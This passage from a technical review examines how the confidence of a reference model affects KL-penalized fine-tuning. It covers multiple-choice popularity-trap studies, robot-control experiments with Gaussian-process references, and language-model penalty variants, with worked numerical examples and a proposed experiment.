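| Condition | Wrong options | Accuracy, 22 models | Llama-3-8B: accuracy, confidence | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% | 57.3%, 0.81 | 32.7%, 0.83 |
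| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the truth | 43.8% | 64.2%, 0.84 | 38.0%, 0.83 |
| Gradient | High, medium and low popularity, all above the truth | 42.4% | 61.2%, 0.83 | 35.4%, 0.82 |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 57.4%, 0.82 | 33.2%, 0.82 |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the truth | 43.3% | 55.7%, 0.80 | 33.1%, 0.82 |
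| None of the above | The most popular and the two least popular | 14.5% | 16.3%, 0.70 | 5.8%, 0.79 |

Accuracy was about the same in the popular trap (43.8%) and the reverse condition (43.3%), slightly above the baseline in both. It would have been much lower in the popular trap if popular wrong options attracted these models strongly. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options may be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. If so, the experiment changes plausibility along with popularity, which would hide some attraction to popular names. The low accuracy in the last condition may reflect a general reluctance to choose "none of the above", which was always the right choice there.

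On EntityQuestions, ECE was lower in the trap than in the baseline for both models (0.194 against 0.237 for Llama-3-8B, and 0.447 against 0.497 for Gemma-2-9B), so the trap did not have the worst calibration either.

The paper nevertheless concludes that models systematically favour popular errors. It reports a correlation of about −0.88 between being correct and choosing a popular option in the trap, and that one model chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time. These results mostly follow from the design. Every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the correct one, so every mistake counts as choosing a popular option, and even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation.

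The paper also notes that 29% of the errors in the trap are on questions that the same model gets right in the reverse condition. But average accuracy was no lower in the trap, so at least as many answers must have been right in the trap and wrong in the reverse condition.

The better evidence for an attraction to popular options comes from larger post-trained models, which Abdallah and colleagues tested on 874 questions that combine several facts. Accuracy fell from 65.1% in the baseline to 58.7% in the trap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini. Drops this large are probably not due to chance. The paper gives no token probabilities for these models, so their confidence in the popular options is unknown.

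Among the open models, whether a model is post-trained matters more than how popular the options are. In the trap on EntityQuestions, average confidence was within 0.10 of accuracy for 14 of the 16 base models, though this does not prove good calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. All six post-trained models were overconfident, by about 0.09 to 0.45. Accuracy in the trap rose with size, from 37.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 57.8% for the largest, the opposite of the trend on TruthfulQA. More factual knowledge helps a model avoid choosing a famous but incorrect name, but it may not help with a false statement that the training documents repeat.

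### The probability left for the truth

None of these four studies reports the probability its models assigned to the true answer on each question, but the multiple-choice study publishes enough to bound the average for questions a model got wrong. It gives each model's accuracy, its average confidence, and an average score that counts the confidence on right answers and 1 minus the confidence on wrong ones. These three figures determine c, the average confidence on wrong answers. On those questions, the true answer's average probability is at most 1 − c, so its average negative log-probability is at least −log(1 − c).

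The table applies this to five models in the popular trap, on the same 874 questions. The last column is an estimate that assumes that the typical wrong answer has confidence c and that the remaining probability is split evenly among the other three options.

| Model | Type | Confidence in wrong answers | Minimum average price | Price with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Base | 0.33 | 0.40 nats | 1.49 nats |
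| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 0.52 | 0.73 nats | 1.83 nats |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Base | 0.67 | 1.11 nats | 2.21 nats |
| Zephyr-7B | Post-trained | 0.73 | 1.32 nats | 2.42 nats |
| Gemma-2-9B | Post-trained | 0.82 | 1.74 nats | 2.83 nats |

Most of these estimates are closer to the uncertain reference's 1.39 nats than to the confidently mistaken one's 6.91. Even from Gemma's 2.83 nats, training with a perfect judge at β = 0.2 would raise the probability of the correct answer to about 0.90. The paper's opening example also looks like uncertainty. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct Marie de' Medici, but with a probability of only 0.276. Since no other option can have been more probable than the one it chose, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.172, and its negative log probability was between 1.29 and 1.76 nats.

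The averages could still hide a minority of corrections that require a very large KL divergence. Abdallah and colleagues summarize how widely four models spread their probability, but the summary conflicts with their full results. It lists an average gap of 0.24 between the probabilities of Gemma's first and second choices in the trap, but an average confidence of 0.83 would require a gap of at least 0.66. The summary is therefore not reliable evidence of how common the extreme cases are. The averages are also for choosing a letter among four visible options, on questions about obscure facts rather than beliefs that people often repeat.

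For a real misconception, post-training could much further increase the KL divergence required to always give the correct answer. Suppose a base model gives the distance theory a probability of 0.9 and tilt 0.1, as the documents do. If post-training multiplies the odds on the model's top answer by 148, tilt's probability falls to 0.00075, and the KL divergence required to always answer tilt rises from 2.30 to 7.20 nats. If the judges in that training know the true cause and consistently reward it, the odds on tilt are multiplied by 148 instead, and the divergence falls to 0.06 nats. A popular belief can therefore produce a confidently mistaken reference model when the judges, whether people or models, share that belief.

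Researchers could measure this with open-weight models. For each misconception on a list, they would add up the probability of many wordings of the true answer under a base model and under its post-trained version, then compare the totals. The list would need misconceptions that models have not already learned to correct from public benchmarks.

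## Robot-control experiments that vary only the reference's confidence

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained robot-control policies against references that share a best guess and differ only in how confident they are in it. They report the experiments in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021 and as a preprint in 2022.

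In these experiments, an expert demonstrates a task a few times, and a reference policy learns to imitate the demonstrations (behavioural cloning). A new policy then learns the task from reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference. The policies take the state of the robot and its surroundings as input instead of a question, and they output an action, a list of numbers such as joint commands, instead of an answer.

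Rudner and colleagues used five simulated tasks. Three were walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. In the other two, a five-fingered hand had to turn a pen to a target position or unlatch and open a door, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each and reward only for success.

### The KL penalty between two Gaussians

Actions here are continuous, so the policy and the reference are usually Gaussian distributions. The mean is the best guess at the right action and the variance expresses the uncertainty. For a single action, if the policy has mean μ and variance σ², and the reference has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the divergence is

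KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

The KL divergence divides the squared difference in means by the reference's variance, so the same difference adds more to the divergence when the reference is more certain. The table gives the divergence in nats for a policy with a variance of 0.01.

| Difference in means | Reference variance 1 | Reference variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
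| 0 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 50 |

The 1.81 nats in the first row are the penalty for being more precise than the uncertain reference, whichever action the policy prefers. They resemble the 1.39 nats for choosing any one answer in the four-answer example. The confident reference gives a smaller total penalty up to a difference of about 0.19. Beyond that its penalty climbs steeply, and at a difference of 1 the disagreement alone adds 50 nats, compared with 0.5 under the uncertain reference.

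This penalty is much larger than in the discrete case, where making the true answer 100 times less likely adds only 4.61 nats. A Gaussian's log probability falls with the square of the distance from its mean in standard deviations, and an action 1 unit from the confident reference's mean is ten standard deviations away. The divergences also add up over joints. If the means of 28 joint commands each differ from the reference's by only 0.1, this adds 14 nats per step under the confident reference and 0.14 under the uncertain one.

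Suppose the reference is a Gaussian with mean 0, and the reward for an action a is −(a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. At β = 0.2, the formula for the optimal policy gives another Gaussian. Its mean is 0.91 if the reference's variance is 1, but only 0.09 if the variance is 0.01.

A confident reference can also make training unstable. The penalty pulls an action a towards the reference's mean with a force of β(a − μ₀)/σ₀². At a distance of 1 and β = 0.2, this force is 0.2 for the uncertain reference and 20 for the confident one. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient of the policy's training loss grows without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero. An optimizer that takes steps this large may never converge to the best compromise between reward and penalty.

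### Why the networks were most certain in unfamiliar states

The usual reference is a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for each state and is trained to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible. Rudner and colleagues plotted the variance of such a network on the door task. It was fairly small near the demonstrations and even smaller away from them, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. Over five runs, the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling as training went on. Given a goal that the demonstrations had not covered, the network produced what Rudner and colleagues call a "confident but incorrect trajectory".

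Their explanation is that the training loss depends only on the demonstrated states. The network uses its limited capacity to fit the expert's actions and their natural variation there, and nothing in the loss rewards it for predicting high variance elsewhere. This explains why the variance is unreliable in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't fully explain why the variance would fall. One possible reason is that training mostly lowers the variance where there is data, and the network extends that trend to states without data.

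A Gaussian process avoids the collapse because it predicts from the similarity between a new state and the demonstrated ones. A function k, the kernel, measures the similarity. If S is the set of demonstrated states, the variance at a new state s is

k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s).

The first term is the uncertainty before any demonstrations, and the second is how much the demonstrations reduce it. With one demonstrated state, an initial variance of 1 and the common squared-exponential kernel, the variance at distance d from that state is 1 − exp(−d²), where d is in units of the kernel's length scale. The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The reference is therefore confident near the demonstrations and close to its initial uncertainty far from them.

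Rudner and colleagues call this variance well calibrated. They mean that confidence varies sensibly across states, which is a looser standard than a measured match between confidence and accuracy.

### The same best guess with different confidence

Their first test used a reference whose mean reached 60% of the best possible performance on the simulated walking and running tasks. They kept that mean and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance shrank, the KL divergence and gradients became very large, training became unstable, and the policy's returns stayed low or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 made the numbers too large for the computer to represent.

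However, a smaller β might have prevented much of the damage. The penalty for a given difference in means depends only on β/σ₀², so cutting the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it as much as a tenfold increase in β. Rudner and colleagues used one fixed β for each class of tasks. All three references were quite confident, so the test compares degrees of overconfidence and does not include an uncertain reference.

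The second test avoids both problems. On the door task, every reference used the mean of the Gaussian process, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself. The references differed only in how their variance changed from state to state. The trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the reference used the Gaussian process's own variance. When the variance came from a neural network, the policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse.

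This is close to a direct test of the claim about confidently mistaken references, though the evidence comes from one simulated task. All the references had the same mean, so where it was wrong, it was equally wrong for each of them, and only their confidence could explain the difference in results. A single smaller β might not solve the problem, because it would also weaken the penalty near the demonstrations, where the reference was worth following.

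The 20% figure is also too low for the size of the penalty alone to explain. A policy that copied its reference would have zero divergence and keep the reference's reward, so the optimal policy can never earn less than the reference. Noise in the sampled actions might account for some of the drop from 80%, since the 80% is for the mean action. The rest must come from the optimizer's failure to find a good policy, which fits the result about exploding gradients. The experiment therefore shows that the overconfident reference both makes the optimal policy worse and keeps the optimizer further from reaching it.

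### Ensembles, variance floors and other repairs

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement is treated as extra uncertainty. On the door task, the ensemble's variance still collapsed in some regions away from the demonstrations, and the policy trained with it did little better. Networks that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off some of their units (Monte Carlo dropout) also failed. The ensemble result is a reason for caution about Cohen and colleagues' suggestion to use ensembles to approximate a pessimistic reference.

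Ensembles did much better on HalfCheetah, a running task, when there were plenty of demonstrations. With all 15, the ensemble, the dropout network and the Gaussian process all beat the earlier methods, and the Gaussian process earned the most reward. With a single demonstration, only the Gaussian process performed as well as it had with 15. The choice of uncertainty estimate seems to matter most when data is scarce.

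Setting a floor that stops the reference's variance from reaching zero is not enough by itself. In Rudner and colleagues' experiments, the references based on single networks and ensembles had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and the policies still failed. A floor keeps the divergence finite, but the reference also has to become less certain in states farther from the demonstrations. Otherwise the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards poor guesses in unfamiliar states. With a floor of 0.01, a difference in means of 1 can still add 50 nats to the penalty. Raising the floor to 1 would reduce that to about 2.3, but it would also remove most of the guidance near the demonstrations.

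They tried several other changes:

- A bonus for higher entropy, which rewards the reference for spreading its probability, reduced the collapse. The variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them, and isolated islands of high variance appeared.
- A penalty on large network weights did not correct the pattern either, and a strong one made the network fit the demonstrations' own variation badly.
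- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With the same variance of 0.01, it would reduce the 50 nats to about 13. It helped slightly on one walking task, but the policy learned nothing useful on either hand task.

The Gaussian process is slower to run. A round of training took 33.6 seconds instead of 19.6 with 5,000 data points on the door task, and 46.5 seconds instead of 12.0 with 15,000 points on HalfCheetah. But the policy reached a stable 90% success rate on the door task within 100,000 steps, about a quarter of the number the best earlier method needed.

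### Neural networks that become uncertain again

Later researchers looked for neural networks that behave like Gaussian processes. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) uses a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions. This layer approximates a stationary Gaussian process, in which the similarity between two states depends only on the distance between them. Far from the demonstrations, the network returns roughly to the broad distribution it started with.

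Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, tested this design on 11 simulated manipulation tasks that reward only success. Compared with a standard network, it clearly helped on six. They describe a standard network's predictions in unfamiliar states as "undefined", a weaker claim than that its variance always collapses. Their comparison is less controlled than the door experiment because they used the new design for both the policy and the reference. The design made the policy's loss much easier to optimize, which could explain some of the benefit.

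Palenicek and colleagues also replaced the imitating reference with a uniform distribution over actions, which is as uncertain as a reference can be. On six of the 11 tasks, the policy then lost the skill it had learned from the demonstrations and never recovered it. Only one task, which involves a coffee machine, needed both the imitating reference and the new network design. So an anchor that is uncertain everywhere can be much worse than one that is confident where it has good evidence. They also found that a weaker penalty works better with a less successful reference, so they used a β of 0.001 instead of 0.01 on four tasks.

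In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. They left pi-0.5 unchanged and trained a smaller policy alongside it, with a KL penalty towards a version of the smaller policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The robot carried out the average of the two models' actions. On six simulated tasks, the combination matched or improved on pi-0.5 alone. Success on a threading task rose from 14% to 92%, but a long assembly task barely improved. A real robot arm learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly in about 28 minutes of practice.

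Scherer and colleagues derive the reward, as well as the penalty, from the cloned policy. The reward is positive for actions like the expert's, negative for other actions in familiar states, and zero in unfamiliar states, provided the cloned policy becomes uncertain there. An overconfident cloned policy would distort both the reward and the penalty. A similar problem arises when a language-model judge shares the reference's errors. Scherer and colleagues' comparisons with other methods change the reward and the penalty together, so they show that the approach can work at a larger scale but do not isolate the effect of confidence.

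### What carries over to language models

The training objective is the same, so the main result should carry over to language models, but the size of the effect probably will not. A language model chooses from a finite set of tokens, and the gradient of its exact KL penalty grows with the logarithm of a probability ratio. In the four-answer example that logarithm is at most about 7, so exploding gradients seem less likely than a policy that keeps the misconception. A long answer can still build up a large divergence over many tokens.

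A bigger difference is that the robot references were wrong in states they had never seen, whereas a language model learns a popular misconception from documents it has seen many times. A Gaussian process would not help with errors learned from the data, because its variance formula contains the demonstrated states but not the demonstrated actions. Once the kernel is fixed, its variance is just as low near a bad demonstration as near a good one. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which reinforces whatever the demonstrators did badly, such as hesitating.

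The robot experiments are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar questions than about the seasons. But the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues measured were mostly well calibrated even on obscure facts, unlike the robot networks. The robot networks may be more like a post-trained model that confidently answers questions its training did not cover.

Rudner and colleagues could also rely on their reward, because the simulator tracks whether the door is open. *FDPP* (2025) describes fine-tuning a robot policy on a less reliable reward, a model learned from human preferences. On a task of pushing an object into place, a weak KL penalty let the policy over-fit the reward model and forget the original task, which the reward did not include.

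Rudner and colleagues want the reference to be permissive in unfamiliar states so that the policy can explore and find better behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect the policy in their setting to exploit a flawed reward, so they want the reference to be restrictive in those states.

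## Language-model experiments that adjust the penalty for confidence

Rudner and colleagues gave the reference a better estimate of its own uncertainty without changing the penalty formula. Researchers working on language models have mostly kept the reference and changed how strongly the penalty applies to each token.

### Additions with one digit too many

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, taught a small, 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers. They first trained it on worked examples with numbers of up to seven digits. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. The model writes out its working one character at a time. At each step of the addition, it copies the remaining digits, adds the last pair and notes the carry.

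Before the reinforcement learning, the model was almost perfect on seven-digit additions. When the first number had eight digits, it got 69% right if the second could be shorter and 49% right if the second also had eight digits.

Most of the model's failures came from a few characters, which Vassoyan and colleagues call critical tokens. While copying a number into the working, the model had to choose between a comma, which leads to another digit, and a bracket, which ends the list. It had never seen a list with an eighth digit, so it sometimes closed the bracket too early or skipped a digit. After a mistake at one of these tokens, the final sum was always wrong.

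The reference was also unusually unsure at these points. Vassoyan and colleagues measure its certainty after a text s as

c(s) = 1 − H(s)/H_max,

where H(s) is the entropy of its distribution over the next token and H_max is the largest possible entropy. Certainty is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. For the seven-digit model, certainty on the critical tokens was 0.13 below its average on the others. For a model that had only learned three-digit additions, the gap was 0.33.

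They then weighted each token's contribution to the penalty by the reference's certainty, raised to a power m:

β · E[ c(s)^m · log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ],

where a is the next token. In the main experiment m was 150. A token with a certainty of 0.999 then keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth.

With this weight, the policy learned eight-digit addition clearly better than with the standard penalty. The learning curves for two critical tokens suggest why. The probability of the correct character rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but often fell back to where it had started under the standard one.

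However, the standard penalty was very strong, because both runs used a β of 5 and the reward never exceeded 1. If the formula for π* applied exactly, training with the standard penalty could multiply the odds of a correct sum by only exp(1/5), or 1.22, raising a success rate of 69% to 73%. The weight can only reduce the penalty, so some of the improvement may have come from a weaker penalty overall, and a smaller β might have had the same effect.

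Results with other exponents suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Over nine random seeds, values of m from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, though the error margins were wide. Training showed signs of instability at 1,000, and performance dropped drastically at 10,000. At that exponent, even a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 0.005% of its penalty, so almost nothing holds the policy to the reference on ordinary tokens. Keeping the penalty where the reference was confident therefore seems to have helped in this task, where the reference was nearly always right when it was confident.

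### What the weight does to a confident error

We can apply the weight to the four-answer example by treating each answer as a single token. With m = 1, the uncertain reference has a certainty of 0, so the penalty for the true answer falls from 1.39 nats to 0. The confidently mistaken reference has an entropy of 0.024 nats out of a possible 1.39, giving a certainty of 0.983, so the penalty falls only from 6.91 to 6.79 nats. At β = 0.2, training with a perfect judge would raise the true answer's probability to 0.14, compared with 0.13 without the weight.

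The weight therefore removes a penalty that was already small and keeps nearly all of the large one. It also means that only the judge's scores determine the answers to open questions. If the judge scores one false answer even slightly above the others, training would now move all the probability to that answer.

With a large exponent, m = 150, the mistaken reference's weight is 0.075 and the penalty for the true answer falls to 0.52 nats, low enough for a perfect judge to correct the misconception almost completely. But a reference that is 99.7% sure of the right answer gets the same weight, because the weight depends on how sure the reference is, not on whether it is right, whatever the exponent. A faulty judge could therefore overturn the right answer just as easily.

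Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty does not address overconfidence. They mention that a Bayesian treatment would capture uncertainty about the model by averaging over all models that are plausible given the training data. However, they take the pretrained model as given. Like the pessimistic imitator, such an average would not reveal an error that all the plausible models share.

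### Holding the confident tokens in place

Later methods apply a similar idea to larger models. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards come from a minority of tokens, the high-entropy ones where a chain of reasoning can branch.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* that high-entropy tokens mostly carry reasoning decisions, while low-entropy tokens mostly carry factual knowledge or complete a word. Their method therefore ranks the tokens within each response by entropy, then applies a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 to the lowest 80% and no penalty to the rest.

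On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.1% with this method and 61.6% with ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, because the ordinary version had none and the new method also allowed larger updates on high-entropy tokens. A more informative test, on programming problems, varied only the β on low-entropy tokens. Accuracy was 26.6% with no penalty, 29.4% with a β of 0.001 and 26.2% with a β of 0.005. Training became unstable and the model repeated itself more without the penalty, while at 0.005 it learned more slowly.

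*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also concentrates the penalty on low-entropy tokens, but does so to stop the policy from losing its remaining variety.

These methods would penalize a model for correcting a popular misconception. A model that has absorbed the wrong account of the seasons will write with high confidence that the Earth is "closer" to the Sun in summer, and the entropy ranking would class that word as knowledge to be preserved. Liu and colleagues call entropy a heuristic proxy for a token's role, and their results come from mathematics and programming, where false factual beliefs probably matter little. A β of 0.001 is also too small to protect a misconception by itself, since by the formula a departure of 6.91 nats would reduce the objective by only 0.007 units of reward. The risk would grow if a developer kept the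 entropy rule but raised β, perhaps to guard against a fallible judge.

### A penalty with a ceiling

*CARE-RFT*, by Li and colleagues, limits how large the penalty can become. Before comparing the two models, it mixes some of the policy into the reference:

M(y) = α π(y) + (1 − α) π_ref(y).

The skewed KL penalty is then β times

Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / M(y) ).

With α = 0 this is the standard penalty. For any larger α, M(y) is at least α π(y), so the ratio inside the logarithm can't exceed 1/α. The divergence therefore can't exceed log(1/α), however little probability the reference assigns to an answer.

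Li and colleagues mostly use α = 0.8, which caps the penalty at 0.22 nats. In the four-answer example, the penalty for the true answer becomes −log(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.16 nats under the uncertain reference and −log(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.001) = 0.22 nats under the mistaken one. The difference between the two references falls from more than 5 nats to 0.06. With a perfect judge and β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives the true answer a probability above 0.999 under either reference.

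The cap also lowers the penalty for moving away from a correct reference. Suppose the reference gives the true answer a probability of 0.997 and a faulty judge gives one false answer an extra unit of reward. Under the standard penalty at β = 0.2, the policy keeps the true answer at 0.87. Under the skewed penalty, the true answer falls below 0.001. Li and colleagues point out that the resistance to removing probability from an answer the reference favours still has no upper limit. But it grows only with the logarithm of the reduction, and one extra unit of reward is enough to overcome it here.

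They describe the skewed penalty as confidence-anchored, but it depends on the policy's own confidence. As the policy puts more probability on an answer, so does the mixture, and the penalty levels off. The certainty-weighted penalty relaxes only where the reference is unsure, whereas the skewed penalty lets a confident policy move away from a confident reference. The skewed penalty is therefore better suited to confidently mistaken references, provided the judge is reliable.

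In training, the cap applies to each token separately, so an answer that departs from the reference at 100 tokens can still build up a total of 22 nats.

### Factual accuracy after training on mathematics

Li and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. They compared three training setups, which used no penalty (now a common practice), the standard penalty, and the skewed penalty, with β = 0.04 for both penalties. They tested the models on held-out MATH problems, with four attempts at each, and on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They calculated ECE from ten sampled answers to each TruthfulQA question, using the share of the most common answer as the confidence.

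| Model and training | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base model | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 |
| 3B, GRPO, no penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| 3B, GRPO, standard penalty | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| 3B, GRPO, skewed penalty | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 |
| 7B, base model | 0.498 | 0.564 | 0.089 |
| 7B, GRPO, no penalty | 0.724 | 0.412 | 0.145 |
| 7B, GRPO, standard penalty | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.095 |
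| 7B, GRPO, skewed penalty | 0.699 | 0.557 | 0.086 |

Training without a penalty improved mathematics most but made both models much less accurate on TruthfulQA. The standard penalty prevented nearly all of that loss, but also about half of the gain in mathematics. The skewed penalty kept most of the gain in mathematics and prevented most of the loss on TruthfulQA. Two other training algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, produced the same pattern.

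TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so its scores have a standard error of nearly 0.02. The fall from 0.489 to 0.350 is far too large to be noise, but the differences between the base model and the two penalized versions could be noise. In a separate comparison of α values, the TruthfulQA score fell steadily as the cap tightened, from 0.480 at α = 0 to 0.458 at α = 0.9, so the skewed penalty may preserve slightly less TruthfulQA performance.

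The experiment is evidence that a KL penalty limits side effects. A policy that scores 0.480, compared with 0.489 for the base model, has probably kept most of the base model's answers, including many of the wrong ones. The results do not show that the penalty makes a model truthful or that it holds misconceptions in place. The reward scored only mathematics, and the penalty applied only to the policy's answers to mathematics problems. No training run rewarded a model for giving up a misconception, so none measured how much the penalty would have hindered that change.

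Another test by Li and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the 3B model without a penalty, using only its wrong answers and lowering their probability, and accuracy fell to 0.29 on MATH and 0.31 on TruthfulQA. They explain that this method applies the same negative signal to every token of a wrong answer, including the correct steps. A model that gets worse at both mathematics and factual questions has more likely lost general ability than acquired new false beliefs.

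The smaller mathematics gain under the standard penalty isn't clear evidence about confident errors either. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the unbounded penalty on tokens the reference considers improbable. But at β = 0.04, a single departure of 6.91 nats reduces the objective by only 0.28, while the reward for a correct answer is 2 higher than for a wrong one. Many small departures could matter more, because a 300-token solution that averages 0.2 nats per token adds up to 60 nats, which reduces the objective by 2.4.

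The 3B base model's ECE of 0.102 implies that all ten samples agreed on a false answer for at most about a tenth of the benchmark, since the gap between confidence and accuracy on each such question is 1. The model got about half the questions wrong, so its samples disagreed on most of its errors. Even on questions that Lin and colleagues chose to provoke popular false beliefs, this base model was seldom as sure of those beliefs as the confidently mistaken reference.

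### Anchoring only the correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes to make the penalty depend on correctness instead of confidence. It splits the KL divergence into three parts and keeps only the one that compares how the policy and the reference divide their probability among correct responses. The policy can then move any amount of probability from wrong responses to correct ones without a penalty, as long as it keeps the reference's proportions among the correct ones. In the four-answer example, only one answer is correct, so moving probability to it incurs no penalty under either reference.

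The method was tested on Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. Without a penalty, chat training lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score. The new penalty prevented 75% of that drop, a forward KL penalty 73%, and the standard penalty 26%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard penalty led to more forgetting than no penalty, which is a reason for caution about relying on the *CARE-RFT* result even for preservation.

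This approach needs a verifier that can tell correct responses from wrong ones. If the verifier is a fallible judge, the penalty will preserve whatever the judge accepts, including misconceptions. The method also samples responses from the reference in advance and drops every question for which none is correct. If the reference gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, the method will nearly always drop the question. The policy can then move away from the reference on that question, but the penalty doesn't help it find the answer.

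### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to train language models against references that give the same wrong answers with different degrees of confidence. Rudner and colleagues' door task is the closest equivalent in robot control. Two language-model studies come close to this experiment in different ways.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines how often training corrects a reference that gives a rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. It focuses on Direct Preference Optimization, which in theory has the same optimal policy as KL-regularized training. If a share s of raters prefers one response to another, perfect training multiplies the reference's odds on the first by (s/(1 − s))^(1/β). With the mistaken reference and β = 0.2, at least about 80% of raters would have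 to prefer the truth for the optimal policy to rank it above the misconception. With the uncertain reference, any majority would be enough.

In practice, training seldom got that far. On one preference dataset, four widely used models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40–42% of cases, or 53–54% after a correction for length. With perfect optimization, the uncorrected figure would typically have been between 93% and 99%, so most of the shortfall from 100% came from training that stopped well before the optimum. Chen and colleagues found that training rarely reversed a wrong ranking, and they proved that even a mild error in the reference can be very hard for this method to correct. They compared whole responses, whose probabilities also reflect length and wording. They also compared different pairs of responses under a given reference, and did not hold an error fixed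 while varying the reference's confidence in it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, produced two models of similar accuracy and different confidence. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The two versions solved 15.2% and 15.8% of test problems at the first attempt, but their average entropy per token was 0.184 and 0.024. The 32-pass version, which was more confident, improved much less in later reinforcement learning. However, the longer training had also pushed some of its weights far from their original values, and each version was the starting point for its own policy. The result fits the idea that overconfidence makes a model hard to correct, but it can't show what effect an overconfident anchor would have.

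A direct test would change only the reference. Researchers could take a model and a set of short-answer questions on which it confidently prefers a false answer, then raise its answer probabilities to a power below 1 and rescale them to add up to 1. This makes the reference less confident without changing how it ranks the answers. With a power of one third, the false answer's probability falls from 0.997 to 0.77 and the true answer's rises from 0.001 to 0.077. The KL divergence for always giving the true answer then falls from 6.91 to 2.56 nats. At β = 0.2 with a perfect judge, the formula predicts that the true answer's probability after training will be 0.93 with the softened reference and 0.13 with the original. Only the answer probabilities should be softened, because softening every token's probabilities would also change the penalty for changes of style.

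Every run should start from the same policy, separate from the reference, that already gives the truth a reasonable probability, perhaps 0.1. If that probability were too low, samples would hardly ever include the true answer, and the experiment would measure exploration instead of the penalty. A further set of runs could start each policy from its own reference, as developers usually do, to measure both effects together.

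The test would also need several values of β, since a smaller β might remove most of the difference. It would need questions that the reference answers correctly but for which the judge rewards a false answer, so that developers could compare the right answers lost by softening the reference with the misconceptions corrected. If a confident reference with a smaller β did as well on both counts as a softened one, a developer could adjust β and ignore the reference's confidence. Repeating the runs with judges of different accuracy would show how much the result depends on the judge.

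These experiments would take little compute, since each of Li and colleagues' runs on the 3B model took about six GPU hours. Softening the probabilities is somewhat artificial, so a follow-up could train references on sets of documents in which different proportions, such as 60% and 99%, state the false answer. Both references would then prefer the same misconception, with confidence learned from the documents.

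## Recalibrating, resetting or dropping the reference

The softening step in the proposed test is a standard technique called temperature scaling. Developers can also replace the reference with a newer copy of the policy during training, or train without one.

### One temperature for every question

In temperature scaling, the power applied to each probability is 1/T, so a temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident.

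At temperature T = 2, the uncertain reference in the four-answer example still gives every answer a probability of 0.25. The mistaken reference now gives the misconception 0.913 instead of 0.997, and the true answer 0.029 instead of 0.001. This lowers the KL divergence for always giving the true answer from 6.91 to 3.54 nats. With a perfect judge and β = 0.2, training then raises the true answer's probability to 0.82, compared with 0.13 under the original mistaken reference.

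Where the reference is confidently right, the same temperature also lowers the KL divergence for always giving one particular false answer from 6.91 to 3.54 nats. If a faulty judge gives that false answer an extra unit of reward, the true answer ends with a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.87 without the temperature. Neither a single temperature nor the certainty weight of Vassoyan and colleagues distinguishes a confidently right reference from a confidently mistaken one.

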